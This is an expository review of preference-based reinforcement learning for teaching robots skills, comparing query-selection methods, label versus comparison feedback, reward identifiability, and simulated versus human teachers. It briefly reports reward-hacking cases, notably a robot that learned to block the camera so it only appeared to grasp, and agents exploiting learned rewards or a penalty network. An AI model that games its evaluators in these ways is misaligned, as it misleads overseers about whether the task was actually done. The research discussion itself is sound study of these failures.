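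gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew w, the settings of the person's reward function, so it measures how unsure the person is. Suppose the robot gives each answer a 50% chance, so the first term is 1 bit. If the clips are nearly identical, the person is also guessing, the second term is 1 bit, and the gain is zero. If the person would choose one clip with 95% confidence, but the robot does not know which, the second term is 0.29 bits and the gain is 0.71 bits.

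*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares information gain with an older rule based only on the robot's uncertainty. The older rule produced pairs of almost indistinguishable options, while information gain produced pairs that were easy to judge. *S-EPOA* does not test its formula against information gain, so it is unclear whether skills improve the choice of question or mainly supply more varied clips.

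Other methods change where the clips come from or which features the program looks for. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs with a lot of motion in clearly different directions. Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after each round of answers and compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. This retraining takes computing time but saves the labeller time. A second network learns which pairs people can judge, and the new policy earns extra reward for being easy to distinguish from the old ones. When the simulated teacher could only judge gaps above 0.4, this method still learned the target posture, while methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to do so within 2,000 questions.

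### Several wanted skills on one scale

Choosing better pairs does not help if the person wants several skills and has no reason to rank one above another. Suppose someone wants Cheetah to learn both running and backflips. A reward model can score the two equally, but the agent may then learn only running, which is easier, and satisfy a diversity reward by running in many different ways.

If the person has running in mind for some answers and backflips for others, the comparisons may not reveal it. Suppose the person has each skill in mind for half the answers, prefers that skill to anything else 95% of the time, and is indifferent between the rest. Running then beats backflips 50% of the time, and each beats falling over 72.5% of the time. A person with one scale, on which running and backflips are both 0.97 above falling over, would give the same percentages.

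Rankings of three clips can distinguish the two cases. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best clip and then of the best of the rest. It predicts the order "running, falling over, backflip" 23% of the time for the person with two aims and 12% of the time for the person with one scale. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses this approach to learn a mixture of several reward functions. But rankings take more effort than comparisons, and the program still has to infer what the person could have named.

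### Naming the kind of behaviour

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask for the name directly. In their method, SRSD, a person watches one segment and either calls it irrelevant or assigns it to one of the wanted kinds. A network q learns to score each kind at each step, and the program turns the totals over a segment σ into probabilities:

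p(c | σ) = exp( Σ q(c | s, a) ) / Σ exp( Σ q(cᵢ | s, a) )

The outer sum in the denominator runs over all the kinds, including "irrelevant". This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares several names for one clip. If the totals are 2 for running, 1 for irrelevant and 0 for a backflip, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Part of each skill code z states which kind the skill should belong to, and the rest is free to vary. This reserves an equal share of the codes for each kind, so the agent cannot spend them all on the easiest one. The reward is

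r = r_explore + r_diverse + w · log p(c_z | s, a)

where c_z is the kind that the code requests. The first two terms reward exploration and diversity, much as in earlier discovery methods. With the probabilities above for a single step, the last term is −0.41 under a code for running and −2.41 under a code for a backflip. The weight w starts at zero and rises to 1 as the labels come in.

Most early behaviour is irrelevant, so random clips would waste the labeller's time. On Hopper, the labeller matched only 2% of randomly chosen clips to a wanted kind of behaviour. SRSD uses its predictions to sort clips by kind, discards those that look irrelevant, and asks about equal numbers from each remaining kind. This raised the share of useful labels above 50% for all four robots tested.

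### How often an answer is informative

Hussonnois and colleagues also argue mathematically that labels cope better with many kinds of behaviour. Let n be the number of kinds, including "irrelevant", and p the probability that a random clip is irrelevant. They assume that the wanted kinds are equally common, so a clip belongs to any given one with probability

x = (1 − p) / (n − 1)

A label is informative if the clip shows any wanted kind, which happens with probability 1 − p regardless of n. For a comparison, the program picks a wanted kind, say backflips, and then draws two clips at random. In the proof, the comparison counts as informative only if the first clip shows a backflip and the second does not, which happens with probability x(1 − x). For large n, this probability falls in proportion to 1/n.

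The table assumes that half of all clips are irrelevant. The last two columns show how many informative answers each kind would receive, on average, from 1,400 questions.

| Wanted kinds | Informative labels | Informative comparisons | Labels per kind | Comparisons per kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% | 350 | 131 |
| 4 | 50% | 11% | 175 | 38 |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 88 | 10 |
| 16 | 50% | 3% | 44 | 3 |

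With a fixed budget, the number of labels per kind falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of kinds, n, grows, while the number of comparisons per kind falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n².

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on how the program chooses the comparisons. A backflip in the second clip is as informative as one in the first, so the chance of an informative comparison is twice as high as stated, although it still falls as 1/n. More importantly, the program doesn't have to draw clips at random. It could use a predictor, as SRSD does for its labels, to pair a likely backflip with something else. The chance of an informative comparison would then depend on the predictor's accuracy and not directly on the number of kinds.

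The program could also draw the clips before choosing the kind. A pair would then be useful whenever the clips show different kinds and at least one is wanted. Under the table's assumptions, the chance of drawing such a pair rises from 63% with two wanted kinds to 73% with 16. However, someone or something has to recognise the kinds first, which amounts to labelling the clips.

The proof also doesn't account for the information in a human's comparison of two clips of the same kind. If both show running, the agent can learn from the comparison which run is better, whereas labels would only identify both clips as running.

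### Tests of labels against comparisons

To test the argument, Hussonnois and colleagues trained a point to move around a circular room in which 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors each counted as a wanted kind of behaviour. After training, they sampled 1,000 skills and measured how many ended in a wanted sector and how much of the wanted area they covered. SRSD covered the sectors evenly however many there were. The comparison method, a version of HaSD, covered them noticeably less well when there were four or more.

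The researchers created HaSD to learn a single reward and later extended it to handle several kinds. They had the knowledge to adapt it properly, but there is no independent version to check theirs against. The paper describes sorting clips by predicted kind for labels but not for comparisons. If the extended HaSD draws its comparisons as the proof assumes, the test confirms the prediction only for that design.

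The task also suits labels because a point is either in the right sector or not. The simulated teacher treats a near miss the same as a distant one. A person comparing two misses could say which came closer, and that would guide the agent towards a sector it has not yet reached.

Simulated locomotion is a better test of comparisons because a run can be faster or slower. The researchers used Walker, Cheetah, Hopper and a four-legged robot, and treated four tasks for each robot as the wanted kinds of behaviour. A program provided up to 1,400 labels or comparisons during two million steps of practice. The researchers then tested a random skill, the best of several skills, and the best skill after further training on the task's true reward.

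After the further training, SRSD was significantly more likely than not to beat each other method on a randomly chosen task. Without that training, its lead over HaSD was not statistically significant. Several competing methods received no human guidance, so beating them mainly shows that knowing the tasks in advance helps. The comparison with HaSD is better evidence about which form of question to ask, and it gives only modest support for labels when there are four kinds.

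Even 40 labels were enough to beat ComSD, a similar discovery method without feedback, although random skills performed worse as the budget shrank from 1,400 labels to 400, 100 and 40. A person could give 40 labels in a few minutes, since 400 took about 20 minutes in a small trial with real labellers. Wrong labels did more damage than a small budget. Performance dropped when 10% of labels were wrong, and untrained skills became much worse when more than half were.

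A more basic restriction is that SRSD fixes the number of wanted kinds of behaviour before practice begins, because each kind needs its own place in the code. The labelling screen lets a person add names as new behaviour appears, but only up to that number. If the robot discovers a useful sideways shuffle after the places have run out, the labeller has to call it irrelevant, and the reward then discourages it. With comparisons, a person could still favour the shuffle without naming it.

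Asking people to label behaviours spares them from comparing two of similar quality, but some behaviours fall between two labels. A person who cannot tell which of two slow runs is faster may also struggle to say whether one of them is a run or a walk.

Labels don't indicate quality within a kind of behaviour, so a sensible procedure would combine them with comparisons. A person could first name the kinds worth keeping, then compare clips within each kind, with the program choosing pairs that differ enough to judge. The labels would prevent running from crowding out backflips, and the comparisons would distinguish a clean backflip from one where the agent lands on its head. Neither SRSD nor S-EPOA tests this combination.

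## What preferences over skills specify, and what they leave open

The case for teaching a robot through preferences over skills is an argument in four steps.

1. People can compare behaviour that they cannot score.
2. A comparison of longer, structured behaviour tells a program more about the task than a comparison of single movements does.
3. An agent that has only approved skills will behave acceptably.
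4. People can therefore specify the behaviour they want without anyone writing a reward function.

Wang and colleagues go further and claim that feedback during training avoids reward exploitation. There is good evidence that people can compare what they cannot score, but the claim about approved skills is much weaker. People approve movements in particular settings, and the agent then uses them in combinations and places that nobody has judged.

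### Comparing what nobody can score

OpenAI's announcement of the method by Christiano's team, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares two ways of teaching a robot to backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the resulting robot did flip, but less elegantly than the one they trained with about 900 comparisons in under an hour. They judged the elegance themselves, and the comparison covers only one behaviour.

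On Ant, a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In a single run, the agent did much better with these preferences than with labels computed from the benchmark's reward, although that reward also included a bonus for staying upright. On the robot tasks, reward models learned much better from comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so much.

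However, people can only compare what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This is a counterexample to the claim that feedback during training sidesteps exploitation, because the feedback itself rewarded the trick. Christiano's team also removed the penalties for large motor forces from its robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see those forces.

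People may also have good reason not to choose, for example if they can't rank a faster car against a safer one. Christiano's team discarded such pairs, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as an informative answer. Their model gives each clip a separate total for each aim and predicts four possible answers. The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of the differences between the clips' totals, while the score for a clear preference grows with the sum of those differences.

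With one plausible choice of settings, the model predicts "incomparable" 82% of the time when one clip is better than another by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on safety. A single reward would treat this pair as a tie. When the clip is better by 2 on both, the model predicts a preference for it 73% of the time. But someone has to state the number of aims in advance. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more aims, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training may settle on a poor fit.

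### Whether longer behaviour tells a program more

Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that structure helps as well as length. The researchers trained a simulated robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, moved far enough from its last point of contact, and did not press too hard. The reward model received all these measurements but failed to learn what a scratch was, even with more comparisons or a larger network. When the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply.

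A skill code could help in the same way. If one code stands for a scratching stroke, the reward model can score that code without recognising a scratch from positions and forces. But the researchers defined the extra input by hand, and it recorded a completed scratch rather than an attempt. SkiP's codes come from compressing recorded movements, so they separate movements that look different, and those differences may not be the ones that matter to the person. For example, a gentle scratch and a painful one could easily share a code.

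### Separating manner from task

In ordinary PbRL, a single reward model has to learn both what the arm should achieve and how it may move. SkiP divides these between two sets of judgements.

| | Ordinary PbRL | SkiP |
|---|---|---|
| How the arm may move | reward model | skills, shaped by labels on recordings |
| What the arm should achieve | the same reward model | reward model for choosing skills |
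| Effect of disapproving a movement | the movement costs reward | the movement becomes rare |
| New judgements for a new task | both | task comparisons only |

Whether a preference becomes a penalty or a restriction affects what the agent does. Suppose the arm succeeds at moving the kettle 60% of the time by lifting it and 95% of the time by shoving it. Success is worth 1, and the agent has learned a penalty of 0.2 for shoving because people dislike it. Shoving then has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for lifting, so the agent shoves. It would lift only if the penalty exceeded 0.35, and the people comparing clips have no way of knowing that their answers must produce a penalty that large. An agent with no shoving skill lifts the kettle whatever the penalty, but fails more often.

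SkiP separates the two only partly. Its soft weights leave some disapproved movements in the skill set, and a teacher comparing clips during the task can still reject a clip because of how the arm moves.

### Where approved skills go wrong

The best support for relying on approved skills comes from HaSD's navigation test. In that test, skills shaped by comparisons reduced, but did not eliminate, the hazard cost of a policy that had no information about hazards.

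Skills that are harmless alone can be harmful in sequence. Suppose people have separately approved putting a plastic bowl on the hob and switching on a burner. Doing the second after the first melts the bowl. With 20 skills there are 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, so nobody can approve every sequence in advance. Task comparisons can correct this, because the state includes the bowl's position on the burner and SkiP's reward model can learn that switching on the burner is a bad choice there. But if the bowl melts only after the clip ends, the teacher has to foresee the danger. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that safety rules set in advance cannot adapt to dangers an agent discovers later, and a fixed set of approved skills has the same weakness.

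A skill can also be acceptable in one state and not in another. Opening the gripper is right when the kettle is on the hob, but wrong when the gripper is holding it above someone's hand. An option's initiation set could express this restriction, but most work on skills leaves out initiation sets. SkiP's behaviour prior depends on the state, so it can favour keeping the gripper closed while the kettle is in mid-air, but it is reliable only in states similar to those in the recordings. A person could instead judge whether each skill is acceptable in the current state, as SEED's trainers did before the robot moved.

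Finally, a task may need a movement that people disapproved of. Suppose 10% of the recorded movements are sharp jerks, and a stuck door opens only with a jerk. If SkiP's classifier gives jerks a score of 0.05 and everything else 0.95, weighting at T = 1 reduces their share of the prior to about 0.6%. To choose a jerk every time, a policy must diverge from the prior by −log 0.006, or about 5.1, compared with 2.3 before weighting. SPiRL's target average divergence in the kitchen is 5, so the agent can still learn to use the jerk, but only just. At T = 0.5 the divergence is about 8.1, and the agent may never find the jerk.

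The restriction that keeps the arm from shoving the kettle also keeps it from jerking the stuck door open. Ordinary PbRL handles the stuck door better, because the jerk stays available and people's comparisons of attempts to open the door can raise its reward. Labelling skills before anyone knows the tasks is therefore risky unless people can later restore the skills they excluded.

### What comparisons cannot determine

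Even unlimited, honest answers may not fix the reward. Let two segments each have k steps and total rewards R₁ and R₂. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises both totals by kc, so the difference between them is

(R₁ + kc) − (R₂ + kc) = R₁ − R₂

The predicted answers therefore stay the same, so no comparison of equal-length segments can reveal c. This applies to SkiP, where every segment has five rewards.

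If every episode has the same length, c doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But suppose an episode ends when the microwave opens and otherwise lasts for 30 skills. Opening the microwave takes four skills and earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the return is 1 + 4c for opening it and 30c for leaving it shut. Once c exceeds 1/26, or about 0.04, the best policy is never to open the microwave.

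Knox and colleagues describe a grid where each step earns −1 point until the agent reaches a goal. Changing −1 to +1 makes the agent avoid the goal, although every comparison stays the same. This problem ruined learning in their grid experiments, with both human and computed preferences, until they added a correction. They suggest that it may partly explain why researchers so often use episodes of fixed length. Whoever decides when an episode ends therefore supplies part of the reward, even without writing a formula. Knox and colleagues also prove that if people's answers instead follow the regret account, enough comparisons do determine the best policies, because adding a constant to each step's reward changes which behaviour counts as a mistake.

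Knox and colleagues also show that error-free answers may not show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A person who never errs ranks winning above the safe outcome and losing below it, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Yet the risky action is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err less often when the difference in value is larger, so its size can be inferred from how often they err.

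*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes what remains undetermined about the reward function even after infinitely many preference comparisons.

| What people compare | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|
| fragments of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | rewards for impossible steps |
| whole episodes, with Bradley-Terry errors | potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent cannot reach |
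| fragments of any length, without errors | at least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an endless episode, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every episode if Φ has the same value in all starting states. The shaping therefore changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

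Comparing fragments of different lengths fixes the zero point because one of them can be empty, and choosing between a fragment and nothing amounts to judging whether the fragment is good or bad. Good-or-bad labels can therefore fix the zero point, which equal-length comparisons cannot do, as well as shape the skills. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for a model that estimates both the average value of a language model's response and the spread of people's opinions about it. Comparisons alone cannot determine either, but two absolute judgements can determine both. If 84% of people rate a response above 0 and 50% rate it above 1, the average must be 1 and the spread about 1.

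Most of this ambiguity is harmless when the agent acts in the environment where people gave their answers, but it matters more after the environment or the skill set changes. An agent that acts through skills can take only the steps those skills allow, so later adding a jerk that frees a stuck door gives it behaviour that the old comparisons never covered. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from an expert's actions may be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently, provided that rewards can depend on the next state.

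Gaps in the comparisons have a similar effect. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that values can be compared only between items linked by similar comparisons. If a teacher compares kettle clips only with each other and microwave clips only with each other, the answers cannot show which task matters more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautiously concludes from such results that learning from preferences can produce useful policies but only partly identifies the underlying reward.

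### Rewards that predict well and train badly

Tien and colleagues studied a failure that is harder to detect. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task, which they computed from a hidden true reward, and tested the models on new pairs from the same source. They then trained agents on the learned rewards.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
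|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing agent above the successful one. The learning algorithm had therefore worked correctly, and the failures came from the reward.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. A spoon at the mouth is better than one 10 cm in front of it, and from this the reward model learned "further back is better" instead of "closer is better". The two rules give the same rankings in front of the face but different ones behind the head, which is where the agent moved the spoon. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms happened to have slightly higher rewards in the data, so the agent folded its arm and spun.

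The figure 52,326 equals the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories, which suggests that the reward models were trained on many comparisons of rather few behaviours. More preference labels for the same clips would not have shown what happens behind the head.

Skills might prevent the spinning, because recordings of people reaching for things contain no such movement. Skills are less likely to prevent the feeding failure. A skill that moves the spoon ten steps towards the mouth is acceptable, but using it once too often carries the spoon past the mouth. The skill prior might discourage this near the face, but it has few recordings to learn from beyond that area. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the data, and performance got worse because the agent exploited the network that calculated the penalty. A skill prior gives its probabilities directly, so it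 avoids that weakness.

Missing information was even more harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food on the spoon, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent that also could not observe the food, but had the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. A reward model may therefore need to observe more than the policy does. This is a concern for SkiP, whose reward model receives no states from within a skill.

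Occasional mistakes by the simulated teacher also made the policies much worse, while the reward models' accuracy stayed high. This is consistent with the theory that errors reveal the size of a preference, because that theory assumes that people judge every pair many times and err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

These results probably overstate the danger for methods such as SkiP, because Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the agent. A teacher who keeps answering questions during training can reject the first clip of a spinning arm. This helps only with faults people can see, so the robot that merely appeared to grasp remains the more troubling case.

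### Habits and attention behind an answer

The same answer can also have several causes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, models the log-odds of choosing the first clip as β(v₁ − v₂) + η, where v₁ and v₂ are the clips' values, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency. If a person chooses a clip of lifting over one of shoving 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, which could come from a large difference in value, close attention to a small difference, or the default tendency.

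| Explanation | v₁ − v₂ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting is better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They are equally good | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoving is better | −1 | 1 | 2 |

All three fit the answers perfectly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither more answers of the same kind nor a larger reward model can distinguish between them. Showing the pair in both orders would reveal a habit of picking the clip on the left, but not a bias towards movements that look familiar.

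With several teachers, even the direction of the ranking can be ambiguous. If two prefer lifting and one prefers shoving, either lifting is better and the third teacher is unreliable, or shoving is better and the other two consistently choose the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) analyses this symmetry in a method that learns the reward and each teacher's reliability together. Starting with a reward of zero lets the first answers set the direction, which works if most teachers are reliable.

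People's own skills are another source of error. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as choosing among habits as well as single actions. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever considering a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If they take the taxi, a program that assumes they considered every option will infer that they like sitting in taxis.

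The model gives each habit (or option) o a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, o)), where β now measures how reliably the person picks the best one. SkiP's policy chooses among skill codes by much the same rule. Suppose the person cares only about time, the taxi takes 30 minutes and the bicycle 20, and β is 0.2 per minute. If they had considered both, they would take the taxi about 12% of the time. Five taxi rides in a row would then have a probability of about 1 in 42,000, so a program that doesn't model habits would almost rule out the true explanation, that the person cares only about time but takes the taxi out of habit.

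Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver who knew convenient but imperfect routes around a small grid. After five trips, their method gave the driver's true reward a probability of 0.55, while also inferring the routes. The standard method gave it less than 0.03. On records of people navigating Wikipedia by its links, adding about 150 habitual destinations raised the accuracy of predicting a player's target from 62% to 66%, a small gain. The method does not yet scale to a robot in a kitchen, because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially as habits are added.

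Cundy and Filan infer preferences from what people do, but habits could also distort the comparisons people make. A person who always lifts a kettle by its handle may reject a clip in which the arm grips the kettle's body, even if that grip is safer for a robot. If that rejection shapes the skill set, the agent loses the safer grip on every later task.

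## How well simulated teachers stand in for people

In most of the experiments described so far, a program computed the labels from a reward or goal that the researchers knew. SkiP's teacher, for example, measured the arm's progress towards the finished task. Few trials used human teachers, and in many of those the researchers did the labelling themselves.

### Why researchers simulate the teacher

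Collecting human answers for a full experiment is slow. SkiP's six tasks, with three runs each and up to 1,000 comparisons per run, could require up to 18,000 answers, which would take 15 to 25 hours at the pace of the 2017 contractors. Each ablation would need a new set of answers, because a different agent produces different clips.

A simulated teacher also makes the experiment repeatable, since another laboratory can run the same formula. Researchers can measure success directly because they know the true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, divides an agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. For example, a return of 800 against 1,000 gives a score of 0.8.

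A simulated teacher reads exact positions and speeds, so its labels cannot show whether a person could judge the same behaviour from a video. They also cannot show whether people would agree with each other. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that crowd workers who see the same two robot clips may give opposite answers, and one worker may answer the same question differently on another day.

People's standards may also change as the robot improves. Someone who has watched a robot fall over 50 times may call any upright walk good, then reject the same walk a week later because the robot limps. This affects good-or-bad labels more than comparisons, since the better of two clips can stay the same while the standard rises. Hussonnois and colleagues expect preferences to evolve as HaSD's agent discovers new skills, but the simulated teachers in their experiments had fixed preferences.

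### What the B-Pref teachers get wrong

To build simulated teachers with human faults, Lee's team started with an oracle that always picks the clip with the higher total reward, then changed one thing at a time.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher total |
| Stochastic | errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistake | gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
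| Skip | declines if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | calls two clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic and myopic teachers come from one formula:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(βR₁) / ( exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂) ),  R = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ

H is the number of steps in the clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach the oracle's. The stochastic teacher has β = 1, which makes it the same Bradley-Terry model already built into the learning program. The myopic teacher has γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as one at the end. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The myopic teacher could therefore prefer a robot that stumbles for most of the clip and recovers at the end to one that walks well and then slips.

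On two walking tasks and two Meta-World manipulation tasks, PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers.

Random mistakes harm learning because the program cannot distinguish them from real preferences, and answers that contradict a confident prediction produce the largest corrections. When 10% of answers are flipped, the best prediction for even the most obvious pair is 90%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only log 9, or about 2.2. Training then does little to separate large differences in quality from very large ones.

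On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, probably because the oracle treats tiny differences as decisive. If two clips have total rewards of 5.00 and 5.01, the oracle always picks the second, and the loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between them. Answering "equal" pushes the gap towards zero instead. Skipping removes uninformative pairs, such as those in which the robot lies on its back in both clips. But the gain from skipping may be smaller per minute than per answer, because a person has to watch both clips before deciding to skip them.

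Hussonnois and colleagues tested short-sightedness with SRSD, whose teacher names the kind of behaviour in a clip. One simulated teacher gave more weight to the end of the clip, and another to the beginning. Both made the skills worse by similar amounts. The researchers suspect the difference between the two was small because the clips lasted only 25 steps.

The 10% error rate looks optimistic next to the human tests of MENTOR, CLARIFY and OPRL, in which people disagreed with the computed answer on 10% to 33% of questions. The mistake teacher also errs equally often on every pair, whereas people err mostly on hard pairs. Some of their "errors" are consistent differences in taste, such as when one person always prefers lifting the kettle and another always prefers shoving it.

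Later work has made the simulated teachers more varied but still doesn't use people. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* simulates a mix of reliable, random and adversarial labellers by setting β to 1, 0 or −1. This tests whether the algorithm can identify those three types, but real labellers may not fit any of them.

### When almost any reward will do

A good score with simulated labels is weak evidence that the labels helped if the agent would have done as well without them. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested for this on the D4RL recordings by replacing every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training four offline algorithms on the result. An early version of this work appears in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021).

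These are the returns for advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 |
| Half Cheetah, replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
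| Kitchen, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression copies the data. The other three algorithms also keep the agent close to the behaviour in the data, because they cannot test actions that aren't in it. So if the data shows good behaviour, the policy will be good whatever the reward.

Even a constant reward can carry information if episodes end when the robot falls. At 1 point per step, a 1,000-step Hopper run scores five times as much as a 200-step run.

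The reward matters when the recordings serve many purposes. The maze recordings show a ball rolling to random places, so copying them does not take the ball to the one place the task requires.

This weakens some of the evidence for learning without a reward model. CPL, IPL and OPPO used human labels on the same two Hopper datasets, and a high score there is not by itself evidence that the agent learned anything from the labels. But the agents in Shin's test were mediocre even with the true reward, so a stronger algorithm may make better use of it. Each of those papers would need its own zero-reward run to show whether the labels helped.

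### Whether SkiP's kitchen data are affected

Shin and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that trivial rewards significantly reduce performance on the kitchen datasets. They report a loss of 25% on the complete dataset, just above their threshold of 20%, and 16.7% on the mixed dataset, although the score printed for the mixed dataset is higher with the average reward than with the true one. Across the four algorithms and three kitchen datasets, they report no loss with the better of the two trivial rewards in six of 12 cases, and never a loss of more than 25%.

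Taking the better of two results inflates the scores for the trivial rewards, and the scores are noisy because there were only three runs. With the BEAR algorithm, a zero reward cut the score on the complete dataset from 0.8 to 0.1. Even so, the kitchen recordings are a poor test of whether an offline method has learned the right reward.

SkiP also takes its expert recordings from the D4RL kitchen, but its agent practises in the simulator rather than learning only from the data. The effect of a zero reward depends on whether SkiP kept SPiRL's penalty for straying from the skill prior. If it did, an agent with zero rewards would follow the skill prior and copy the human operators, who usually opened the microwave first. It might therefore succeed quite often at the microwave task without any comparisons.

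The skill prior alone would do much worse on a specific sequence such as the kettle, the burner and the cabinet, since the same policy would have to do all six tasks. SkiP's comparison also shows that the reward matters, because agents with identical skills did worse on five of the six tasks when they learned from success labels. The trivial-reward problem therefore probably affects SkiP's easiest tasks more than its main result. Running the skill prior alone on each task would show how large the effect is.

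### Trials with real labels

The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues are still among the most useful, because contractors gave most of the labels after reading a one- or two-sentence description. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful, except on Ant, where human labels did better. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer computed labels. The researchers suggest that human labels may have done worse because of errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.

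Shin and colleagues recruited six people and asked each for 100 comparisons in the medium-sized maze, but each training run used only 15 of them. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward 100, the average score per person was 83 with randomly chosen questions and 81 with questions chosen by disagreement. With computed labels, the scores were 72 and 86. Using human labels therefore reduced performance little or not at all here, and since a trivial reward does worse than a random policy in this maze, the high scores are due to the labels. All six people also taught the agent to circle an open room anticlockwise. However, a ball in a maze is much easier to judge than a robot's grip on a kettle, so human labels may not work as well for harder tasks.

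HaSD collected 1,400 comparisons from its own research team in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. The team compared still pictures of routes, which are quick to judge but don't show speed or hesitation. The routes came from agents the team had already trained. A reward model fitted to the team's answers then acted as the teacher while a new agent learned. The resulting skills were about as good as those from the hand-written reward, though noisier.

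This is weaker evidence than a trial with a person present throughout. The reward model could handle any number of queries and always gave the same output for the same query, so the test left out the fatigue and inconsistency that a human trial should measure. No one watched the new agent either. If it had found a way of moving that the old routes did not include, the reward model would have scored it by extrapolation.

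In SRSD, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels during training, in 12 sessions of about a minute and a half each, on a navigation task with four kinds of wanted behaviour. The skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, but SRSD reports no score for the difference.

People's labels disagreed with the program's 30% of the time, but this figure is not a human error rate. Some of the disagreement arose because the program rejected routes ending just outside a target area, which people often accepted. The program also answers partly at random. If a clip earns half the reward needed to guarantee a "relevant" label, the program calls it relevant half the time, so two of its labels for the same clip would differ 50% of the time.

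| Trial | Labellers | Labels | Time | Result against computed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | mostly contractors | 700 per task | about 35 to 60 minutes per task at their usual pace | worth half as much to equally much, better on Ant |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | mostly contractors | 5,500 per game | up to five hours | similar or slightly worse |
| Shin and colleagues, maze | six recruited people | 100 each, 15 used per run | not reported | no clear loss |
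| HaSD, navigation | the authors | 1,400 | one hour | similar but noisier |
| SRSD, navigation | the authors | 400 | 20 minutes | similar by eye |

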